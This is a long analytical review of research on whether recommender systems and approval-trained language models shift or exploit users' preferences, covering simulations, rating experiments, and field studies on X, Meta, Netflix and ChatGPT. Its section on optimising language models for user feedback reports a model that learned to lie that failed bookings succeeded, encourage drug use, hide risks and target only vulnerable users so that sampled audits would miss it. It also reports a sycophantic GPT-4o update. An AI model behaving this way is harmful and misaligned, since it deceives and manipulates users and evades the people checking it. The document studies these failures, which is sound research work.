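The researchers gave the simulated users tastes that shift towards whatever is convenient, and made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that moving users towards those tastes raised engagement. They say they chose this setup so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The test therefore doesn't show how often real recommenders steer users' tastes.

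### Which taste should count

Any penalty on changing people's tastes needs a standard for judging the change. In the first travel example, the reader saw twenty travel essays while their liking for travel rose from 0.52 to 0.83. The essays were worth a total of 10.4 by the reader's initial taste, 13.8 by their taste at each moment, and 16.6 by their final taste.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, and find a weakness in each:

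| Taste used to judge the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The taste at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The final taste | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| The initial taste | Can lock in a taste that the person would have outgrown |
| The taste the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve on it |
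| The taste at each moment, with any influence on taste forbidden | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| The taste at the present step, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| One taste selected as the correct one | Requires somebody to decide which is correct |
| Every taste the person could come to have, all of which must accept the result as no worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

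They argue that existing systems already make this choice implicitly. A recommender trained on clicks over time roughly follows a person's taste at each moment. The usual form of RLHF resembles the final-taste standard, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Judging results by a person's initial taste can go wrong, even though it seems the safest choice because a system that ignores later tastes would appear to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates it. The result is still a success by his initial taste, so the system keeps encouraging him.

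Bob's case is also difficult because the ratings don't show whether the influence on him is desirable. Before he sees the conspiracy content, he wants never to see it, and afterwards he always wants to see it. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with exactly the same numbers. If the content were piano lessons that a child resists and later values, we might side with the later self. No formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two cases.

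The last standard in the table requires all of the reader's possible selves to agree, so designers don't have to choose between them. In the first travel example, it would permit the travel essays if the alternative were no essays at all, worth 0, because the reader's liking for travel never falls below 0.52. It would block them if the alternative were history essays. A single history essay would raise the liking for history to 0.525, so the reader could come to prefer history and, with that preference, would object to the travel essays. The standard would also block the conspiracy content and the piano lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept such caution or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

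All eight standards assume that a recommendation is good because it satisfies some version of a person's preferences. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) describe this assumption as the dominant justification for recommender systems. They challenge it and argue that these systems lack a coherent normative foundation.

### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a language model learns when its reward is a user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, another language model gave its responses a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on those verdicts. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

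- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. A check of a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behavior.

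Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

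Williams and colleagues instructed one model to reward harmful encouragement, and gave the vulnerable simulated users background details implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These details gave the trained model a clue to who was vulnerable, which may be clearer than anything real users reveal. The researchers acknowledge that the feedback doesn't represent real users in general, but consider it plausible for a small minority. Approval from real users can also push a model towards flattery, as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests.

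Most of this behaviour isn't steering in the sense of the history essays, because the therapy and political conversations had only one exchange. The model could exploit users' readiness to approve, but it could not raise later ratings by changing them. The advice setting came closest to steering, because a simulated user who was persuaded to do the harmful thing had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. The simulated users also had no taste that lasted from one conversation to the next, so the experiment can't show whether such training would change what people like.

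### Simulations of diversity

Other simulations don't model taste, but test whether recommendations narrow what people consume. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started from real Amazon purchase histories, then simulated further purchases while regularly retraining the recommender on the results. They found that this feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more varied but concentrated total demand on fewer products.

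*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a 2026 paper by the same group, gives a different interpretation. The researchers simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, with eight recommenders. They varied the share of choices taken from the recommended list, called the adoption rate, from zero to 100 percent. At the end of the two years, individuals' consumption was generally more varied at higher adoption rates, especially in music. But within each run, individual variety fell from month to month, so the paper calls the apparent increase illusory.

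That conclusion seems too strong. Variety fell at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused the decline in those runs. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date would isolate the recommender's effect, and that comparison generally favours the group's earlier interpretation.

The decline probably comes in part from the rule for choices made without a recommendation. Simulated users choose from a set of candidates, 40 percent of which are the items they have consumed most often, so the simulation encourages repetition from the start. The formula scores each candidate using its popularity, a bonus for rare items and random noise, but not what the item is. The users therefore have no preference for particular kinds of item, such as jazz or gardening tools, that a recommender could change.

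The researchers' measure of variety, the Gini coefficient, can also mislead. It is zero when a person has consumed all their items equally often and rises as consumption becomes more uneven. Someone who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, the most varied result possible. Someone who plays one artist eleven times and nine others once each scores 0.45, although they heard five times as many artists. For one of the recommenders on Last.fm, the researchers attribute the apparent gain in variety to people spreading their listening more evenly over music they already played.

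The concentration of total demand depended heavily on the recommender and the market. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient across all products from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, so a few products accounted for most of the sales. On Last.fm, the changes were small.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates how recommended videos change users' opinions. Each user has an opinion between −1 and 1, which shifts when they watch a video. The recommender favours videos similar to those the user watched longest or liked. Initially neutral populations became more polarised, but already polarised ones did not. Adding neutral videos reduced polarisation when there were few viewpoints to choose from, and so did promoting videos popular with everyone. These results depend on the assumed rule for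 how a video changes an opinion, which Davidson and Ye did not fit to data from real viewers.

### When less accurate recommendations satisfy more

In the earlier example, boredom removed the lock-in, but it can also make lock-in worse. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a model published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The model assumes that people enjoy a style more as it becomes familiar, then tire of it, and that a rest from the style restores their enjoyment.

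A simple example shows how this can trap an accurate recommender. Suppose familiarity f runs from 0 to 1 and enjoyment is 4f(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.5. Each showing closes a tenth of the gap between familiarity and 1, and each round without a showing reduces familiarity by a tenth. The reader starts with familiarity 0.5 for travel essays and 0.1 for history essays, so their enjoyment is 1.00 for travel and 0.36 for history.

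A greedy system given these exact figures shows travel. After twenty showings, enjoyment of travel has fallen to 0.23, but enjoyment of history has fallen to 0.05 because the reader has nearly forgotten it. The system therefore keeps showing travel, and enjoyment continues to fall towards zero. Strictly alternating the two would have kept enjoyment of both close to 1. Even a system that showed history by mistake one time in five would keep average enjoyment at about 0.6 in the long run.

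In Knight's model, a recommender might fall into this trap for two reasons. The first is a short time horizon, since companies usually test changes for weeks or months, while appreciation of a new genre can take years to develop. The second is a wrong explanation of the data. If a system treats low engagement with unfamiliar styles as a sign of poor quality, it stops showing them, and the engagement it then observes confirms its predictions, so it can be very accurate while serving people badly.

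*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Knight checked the mathematical results with 1,000 simulated trials. In the version with the wrong explanation, the rate at which the system tried unfamiliar content fell to zero. Moderate prediction errors raised long-run satisfaction because they gave people a rest from their favourites and a chance to get used to something else. Large errors lowered it because the system lost too much information about what people liked.

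Knight did not test the model on people, and the benefit of errors depends on the assumed rise and fall of enjoyment. Under the first travel rule, in which liking only grows, errors would slow the growth in the reader's ratings. Knight also considers errors a second-best remedy and recommends longer evaluation periods, deliberate exploration and models that track familiarity. A system that tracked familiarity and planned far enough ahead could schedule the rests itself. It would also be steering the reader, because it would choose essays for their effect on the reader's future taste.

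## Experiments on people who are shown predictions

An experiment lets researchers measure how a reader responds to a recommendation, whereas in a simulation they decide the response themselves. The researchers randomly vary what people see, then compare the resulting ratings, expectations and behaviour.

### Re-rating films beside a false prediction

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked members of MovieLens to rate films they had already rated. Beside some of the films, the site showed a supposed prediction that was really the member's own earlier rating, unchanged or moved one point up or down.

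When members rated something again, their new rating matched the first 60 percent of the time, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan, and more often when the displayed prediction was accurate. When the prediction was too high or too low, ratings tended to move toward it. According to *Good ratings gone bad*, a news summary of the research from innovations-report, the displayed prediction could turn a negative rating into a positive one, or the reverse.

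Researchers who use repeat ratings to measure noise should therefore hide the predictions. Otherwise people will look more consistent than they are, and the estimated accuracy ceiling will be too high.

In another experiment, members rated films they had not rated before. Some saw skewed predictions and others saw only accurate ones, and both groups tended to rate towards the prediction they were shown. Members could detect systems that manipulated predictions, which may discourage services from doing it crudely. But a member who senses that a site's predictions are off may still not know how much a prediction has changed their own rating.

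### Ratings taken straight after viewing

The members in Cosley and colleagues' study rated films from memory, so they may have used the displayed number to fill in what they had forgotten. Adomavicius and colleagues ruled this out by having people rate something they had just watched or read. The figures below come from a 2011 workshop paper on their experiments, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

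In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most also saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars, either before or after watching. Some who saw it beforehand also read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Gap |
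|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average.

The prediction had a similar effect when people saw it after the episode, too late to change how they watched. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it probably influences people while they are deciding on their rating. This suggests that the display changed the reported score more than it changed people's enjoyment. But each group had only about 30 people, so the 0.15-star difference between the first two gaps has a standard error of about 0.33. Seeing the prediction before the episode could have had a sizeable extra effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

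The result for reliability has the same problem. The gap was statistically significant with the ordinary wording but not with the tentative wording, and the researchers take this as evidence that people discount a less reliable system. But the two gaps differ by 0.45 stars, with a standard error of about 0.35, so this comparison is weak evidence.

The second experiment used real predictions from a recommender trained on the first group's ratings. The recommender chose an unseen programme for each of 197 new people. It showed some of them its true prediction, others a prediction 1.5 stars too high or too low, and the rest no prediction. On average, people rated the programme 0.40 stars above the true prediction when the displayed one was too high and 0.12 stars below it when the displayed one was too low. The high and low displays differed by 3 stars and the resulting ratings by 0.52, so ratings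 shifted by 0.17 stars per star of distortion.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes, then 40 more with predictions beside them. The researchers left ten of these predictions unchanged and moved the other thirty by up to 1.5 stars:

| Change to the displayed prediction | Average rating minus true prediction |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.53 |
| −1.0 | −0.41 |
| −0.5 | −0.23 |
| None | −0.20 |
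| +0.5 | +0.07 |
| +1.0 | +0.28 |
| +1.5 | +0.53 |

Ratings of the jokes moved by an average of 0.35 stars per star of distortion, about twice as much as ratings of the television programmes. People may hold weaker opinions about the thirtieth joke in a row than about a programme they have watched for twenty minutes. The effect did not depart significantly from a straight line, so there was no sign that people ignore small distortions or resist large ones.

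People differed widely in how much the display affected them. The correlation between the distortion and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of that range must be due to chance, because each person rated only 40 jokes while seeing a prediction.

### What the display does to the model

A service that displays predictions collects ratings that those predictions have already influenced, then uses the ratings to test and retrain the model. Suppose a reader would give a history essay 3.0 stars if they saw no prediction, but the site displays 4.5. At the rate measured for jokes, the expected rating is:

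3.0 + 0.35 × (4.5 − 3.0) ≈ 3.5

The prediction was 1.5 stars too high, but the service records an error of only 1 star and retrains the model on 3.5.

When the reader sees the predictions, their error still shrinks as ratings accumulate, but more slowly. Suppose the model predicts the average of the reader's ratings so far, the first rating is an unrepresentative 4.5, and the reader's true average is 3.0. After nine more ratings, the prediction would be 3.15 if the reader saw no predictions. If each new rating moved 35 percent of the way towards the displayed prediction, it would be 3.37, an error about two and a half times as large.

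Showing people predictions can also make a more accurate model score worse in a test than a less accurate one. Suppose the old model predicts 4.5 for an essay, a new model predicts 3.0, and the reader would rate it 3.7 without seeing a prediction. The new model is slightly closer. But if the reader saw the old model's 4.5, they would enter about 4.0, which is 0.5 stars from the old prediction and 1.0 from the new one.

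These calculations assume that a model's ordinary errors influence people as much as the artificial distortions did. The joke experiment allows a rough check, because some participants also rated ten jokes without seeing a prediction. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that the recommender's measured root mean squared error was 1.07 stars for those jokes and 0.99 for jokes shown with their true prediction, which is about 7 percent lower. For comparison, the Netflix Prize target was a 10 percent reduction.

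If the 35 percent pull had applied to the whole error, the error would have fallen to about 0.70. The actual reduction may have been smaller because much of the error was random noise in people's answers, which displaying a prediction doesn't remove. The comparison is also imperfect because the jokes without predictions always came last. In the television experiment, displaying the true prediction did not reduce the error (0.97 stars compared with 0.95), but with about 50 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest reduction.

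### Reducing the pull

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested whether displaying predictions differently would reduce the bias in people's ratings. Graphical displays biased ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the bias completely. This is partly because a number has more influence when it is on the same scale as the answer, an effect called scale compatibility. People can copy "4.5 stars" straight into a five-star form, but they have to translate a partly filled bar into stars first.

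The same researchers also explored correcting the ratings afterwards, in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*. If a displayed prediction always pulled a rating 35% of the way toward it, a service could subtract 0.35 times the prediction from the rating and divide the result by 0.65. A rating of 3.5 entered beside a prediction of 4.5 would then be corrected to about 3.0. But the pull seems to vary between people. If a reader ignores the prediction and enters 3.5, the same formula wrongly lowers their rating to about 3.0.

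A service can avoid the need for a correction by collecting some ratings without showing predictions. It would probably have to hide each prediction until the person had entered a score, because people in the first television experiment who saw the prediction after watching were still influenced by it. The predictions would then be less help to people deciding what to read.

### Separating awareness from information

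In their MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues compared recommending a film with merely bringing it to mind.

For each of about 1,000 users, researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. In each group, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to appear only in a survey, and one to appear in neither. The survey showed a film's title and poster and asked users what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. This made users think about the film without telling them that the site recommended it. The survey also included some of the recommended films, so the researchers could track how expectations changed.

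The experiment lasted six months. These are the results for groups in which the site had recommended or asked about at least one film:

| Treatment | Share of films watched |
|---|---|
| Withheld | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.2% |

The paper's introduction describes the 1.8-point effect of recommendation as the whole difference between recommended and withheld films, but in the regression this effect is in addition to the survey effect.

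The relative sizes of the two effects depend on how the researchers count viewings. The table uses their stricter measure, which requires either a recent viewing date or a rating for a film the user had earlier marked as unwatched. Counting every new rating as a viewing raises the survey effect to 1.1 points and lowers the additional effect of recommendation to 1.3. The question may have prompted some users to rate films they had seen long before, which would inflate the looser measure.

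Recommended films appeared on the home page, where users could see the predicted rating and click through to a trailer, plot summary and cast list. The survey offered none of these. Recommendation raised the chance that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2 percent, while the survey had no measurable effect. Some of the 1.8 points may therefore come from users seeing the film more often and having easier access to information about it, not from the recommendation itself.

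On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how certain users were or on the gap between the rating they expected and the rating the site predicted. Even for the least certain users, the estimates imply that uncertainty fell by only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 and that the gap shrank by only about 0.055 stars.

Users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it, and about 3 points less likely if they were completely unsure than if they were certain. At those rates, the changes in expectations would account for only about 0.1 points of the effect on viewing. This figure is probably too low, because the researchers could measure new expectations only for films that users had not yet watched, which excluded any film that a recommendation had persuaded someone to watch. Still, the evidence that recommendations increase viewing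 is much stronger than the survey evidence about why they do.

In the current version of their paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information matters more than awareness, and that information is particularly important for less experienced users.

### What people already know about unseen films

MovieLens later asked members across the site what ratings they expected to give movies. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) published the answers in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* and warned that the people who respond are not a representative sample. Members ignored 98.8 percent of the 3 million prompts, according to *You Know What You Will Like*, which compares the answers with the ratings members gave after watching.

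Only 551 of the 26,020 expectations could be compared with a later rating. For those films, members' expectations had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for the better recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the member's expectation to all the available predictions and features reduced the squared error by 26 percent.

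Members who expected to give a film four stars may later give it four to be consistent. The researchers tested this using films that members had rated years earlier but then reported not having seen. The expectation came after the rating, so it could not have influenced it, but the correlation between the two was still 0.67. Some members may have half-remembered the film, which would also raise the correlation. Recommenders predicted the ratings of these older, heavily rated films at least as well as members did.

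Members had a smaller advantage in ordering films. Given two films that a member later rated differently, the member's expectations ordered them correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the site and 64 to 67 percent for the trained recommenders. The difference between members and the trained recommenders was not statistically significant.

### People who steer the recommender

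People can also change their behaviour to influence the model. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them.

The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no new information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

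People who thought likes and dislikes mattered more used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered more. People who expected personal recommendations used likes and dislikes on 3.6 more songs than people who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and listened to each song for about 18 percent less time. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment during the session to give the algorithm more information.

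Participants might just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also used the player's other buttons more, although nobody had told them that the study tracked those clicks. That is reasonable evidence against this explanation, but people may also pay more attention to a task when they expect something from it.

The researchers found no strong evidence that telling people what the algorithm tracks changed behaviour more among those who expected recommendations. This result fits the strategic explanation less well, because those people had the most to gain from the information. They suggest that people brought habits from services such as Spotify and used likes to shape their recommendations whatever the instructions said.

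The experiment also doesn't establish that people misreported their tastes, since someone who likes twelve songs instead of six may sincerely enjoy all twelve. The evidence that people send misleading signals comes from the survey afterwards, in which nearly half the participants reported acting strategically on the services they normally use. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid seeing too much of it. Others kept separate accounts for different moods or used a private browsing mode.

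Both kinds of behaviour cause problems for a preference model. If a site announces that likes now matter more, the number of likes may nearly double without any change in how much people enjoy the content. And if a reader enjoys celebrity gossip but skips it to avoid getting a page full of it, the model will predict that they dislike it. The reader gets the page they want, but the rater weights no longer measure how much they like each item.

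### Testing for a change in taste

Cosley and colleagues, Adomavicius and colleagues, and Cen and colleagues all measured people's responses during the experiment. None of them tested whether people later liked a kind of film, joke or song more than before. The MovieLens experiment lasted long enough for tastes to change, but it measured expectations about individual films and whether people watched them.

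The paper's closest evidence is that watching a film made users more certain about how they would rate similar films, but being recommended a film did not. This fits the idea that people learn about their tastes by trying things. It doesn't show that their tastes changed, because a user who already disliked westerns could become more certain of that.

*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022) used a design better suited to the question. The researchers followed people for twelve weeks and repeatedly gave them a questionnaire about electronic music, starting before the recommendations began. For more than half the participants, electronic music made up less than 15 percent of their listening, so their tastes could still broaden. The questionnaire measured their openness to listening to the genre, their implicit associations with it, and their stereotypes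 about it.

These measures are closer to taste than counts of songs played, but a listener could also become more open to the genre by discovering a style they would have enjoyed all along. It would help to have people rate the same few tracks before the twelve weeks and again some weeks afterwards, because discovery is a less likely explanation for a higher score when they had already heard the track. Familiarity could also raise the score, so a comparison group would need to hear the test tracks equally often but receive no electronic music recommendations in between.

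## Field experiments and incidents on deployed systems

Experiments on deployed platforms can follow thousands or millions of people for weeks while they use a service more or less normally. But most platforms choose what to show by predicting clicks, replies and viewing time. Only a few, such as the video services that survey some of their viewers, predict anything like a rating. A reader can spend twenty minutes on an infuriating essay and then give it one star, so evidence from platforms that predict behavior applies only by analogy to systems that choose items by predicted ratings.

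How well the analogy holds depends on the finding. A result that arises because a system gets no feedback on items it never shows should also hold for systems that collect ratings, since they get no ratings for those items either. A result about which content a feed promotes may not hold, because people might give that content low ratings.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. One showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. In the other, an algorithm selected and ordered the posts, including some from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid US users to keep to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The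 researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. These are the differences, in percentage points, from similar users who kept their old feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 users compared) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 users compared) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
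| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching on was statistically significant, while no effect of switching off was. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The estimate for switching off was 0.02 in the same direction. Its reported significance level implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original effect. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or hostility towards the other party.

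Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11.3 percent and 26.7 percent. People also began to follow more conservative activists after the researchers switched their algorithm on. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off doesn't remove them. Among participants who ran the extension at the end, the conservative share of the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those newly exposed to the algorithm than for those who had never switched.

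No participant switched the algorithmic feed on and then off again, so the evidence of persistence comes from comparing different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control.

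A rating-based system could retain the effects of an old selection rule in the same way. If a recommender leads a reader to give high scores to travel essays, those scores stay in the training data after engineers replace the rule. The direction of the political shift is less likely to generalize to such a system, because it depended on what X's algorithm promoted in 2023. The experiment also measured opinions, not how much people liked conservative posts.

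### Why Meta's experiments found no effect

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, found no such political effects. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Those moved to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes.

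*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that kept the algorithm but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes and beliefs changed detectably.

These results are compatible with those from X, because both Meta experiments took away something people were already used to, and switching the algorithm off had no political effect on X either. If years of algorithmic selection had already shaped whom people followed and what they thought, a few months without it might not undo that. But the Meta results are equally compatible with an algorithm that never changed anyone's views, and an experiment that only switches it off can't distinguish the two explanations.

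Results also depend on the measures chosen. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that stable attitudes rarely respond to short product changes, and party allegiance didn't change on X. It also calls the chronological feed a poor baseline because people like its content less and use the platform less, so switching feeds changes both what they see and how much they see.

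Immediate reactions are easier to shift. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an experiment that asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual tweets. They felt warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. The paper does not establish whether such reactions last. It also points out that experiments on individual users miss any effect on what people write. If an algorithm promotes angry posts and people respond by writing more of them, users in the comparison group see angrier posts too.

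### One sleep reminder among 400 videos

The short-video experiment by Luo and colleagues concerns the recommender's blind spot more directly. In it, reminders to go to bed raised late-night use by 14.75 percent. The platform had 28 celebrities record the reminders. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to these clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each user received at most one boosted clip, in a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day.

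The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them eligible for the boost. Only 18.5 percent of the eligible users received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the others. The 14.75 percent is an average over all eligible users. Late-night use rose by an estimated 93 percent among people who received a clip because of the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, the eligible group was still using the app 3.6 percent more at night than the comparison group.

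Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender data it had lacked, a process they call forced exploration. Before the campaign, the recommender had too little evidence that some users liked celebrity content, so it did not change what it recommended to them. Their responses to the boosted clip provided enough evidence, and their later recommendations changed even though the bonus had ended.

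Several results fit this account. After the campaign, the platform recommended more from categories whose viewers also tended to watch celebrity content, and less from unrelated ones. Viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking system doesn't control, stayed the same, so the clips probably didn't just make people fonder of the app. People also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching, though the same pattern would appear if viewers had become less choosy.

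The sizes of the changes are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose from 2.03 to about 2.04 percent, a relative increase of only 0.58 percent. Even if all the extra celebrity videos went to the 16 percent of users whom the boost reached, each would have received about one more every three or four days. That seems too few to explain the researchers' estimate that these users' late-night use stayed 22 to 43 percent higher for several weeks. Games gained more than celebrity content did. Better choices within each category might account for the rest of the increase in late-night use, but that extra use could also have caused some of the shift in recommendations, if people watch more games at night.

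The researchers also expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates were highest for those users, at 1.1 and 1.7 percent, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a tiny change in selection can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence about why. The platform didn't ask users whether they were glad to have stayed up. Their ratings of individual videos might not have revealed a problem, because someone can enjoy every clip they watch at 3 a.m. and still wish they had gone to sleep.

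### What personalisation adds to viewing on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues estimated how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026). They fitted a model to 35 days of choices by about two million US users among roughly 7,000 titles. Each day, a user in the model watches one title or nothing. The chance of choosing a title depends on how well it matches the user's current preferences, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The model calculates those preferences from the user's past viewing.

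The study included a randomised experiment, but only to check the model. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles. The researchers compared the resulting shifts in viewing between titles with the shifts the model predicted, and found a correlation of 0.86. They then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

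| Replacement | Change in the chance of watching anything on a given day | Change in the concentration of viewing on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, as in older recommenders | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

No users received any of these replacements. The experiment tested the model on changes about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, but replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate the current system's advantage. But they suggest the true losses could be larger, because people would probably come to trust worse recommendations less.

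People are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average user is without the recommendation. The researchers attribute 51 percent of this gap to the recipients' existing interest in the title, 7 percent to the boost that a recommendation gives an average user, and 42 percent to the extra boost it gives the recipients.

The model's assumptions probably produce much of that last figure. Suppose a recommendation doubles everybody's chance of watching a documentary. An average user's chance rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and a documentary fan's from 0.7 to 1.4 percent. Of the 1.3-point gap between the fan with a recommendation and the average user without one, existing interest accounts for 0.6 points, the ordinary boost for 0.1 and the fan's extra boost for 0.6, or 46, 8 and 46 percent. These shares are close to Netflix's, although the fan is no more responsive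 in proportional terms. Zielnicki and colleagues give each title's recommendation the same bonus for all users, which multiplies their chances by roughly the same factor when those chances are small.

None of this measures a change in taste. If a user watches a recommended documentary, it enters their viewing history, and the model updates its estimate of their preferences in the same way whatever their reason for watching. The researchers make no claims about how much users benefit from the recommendations.

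### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, partly on user approval. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

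OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the update also made changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

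A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can make training push a model towards flattery. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.6 points on the main signal and loses by 1 point on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings have 30 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.12 points. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.04. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much of the problem that data caused.

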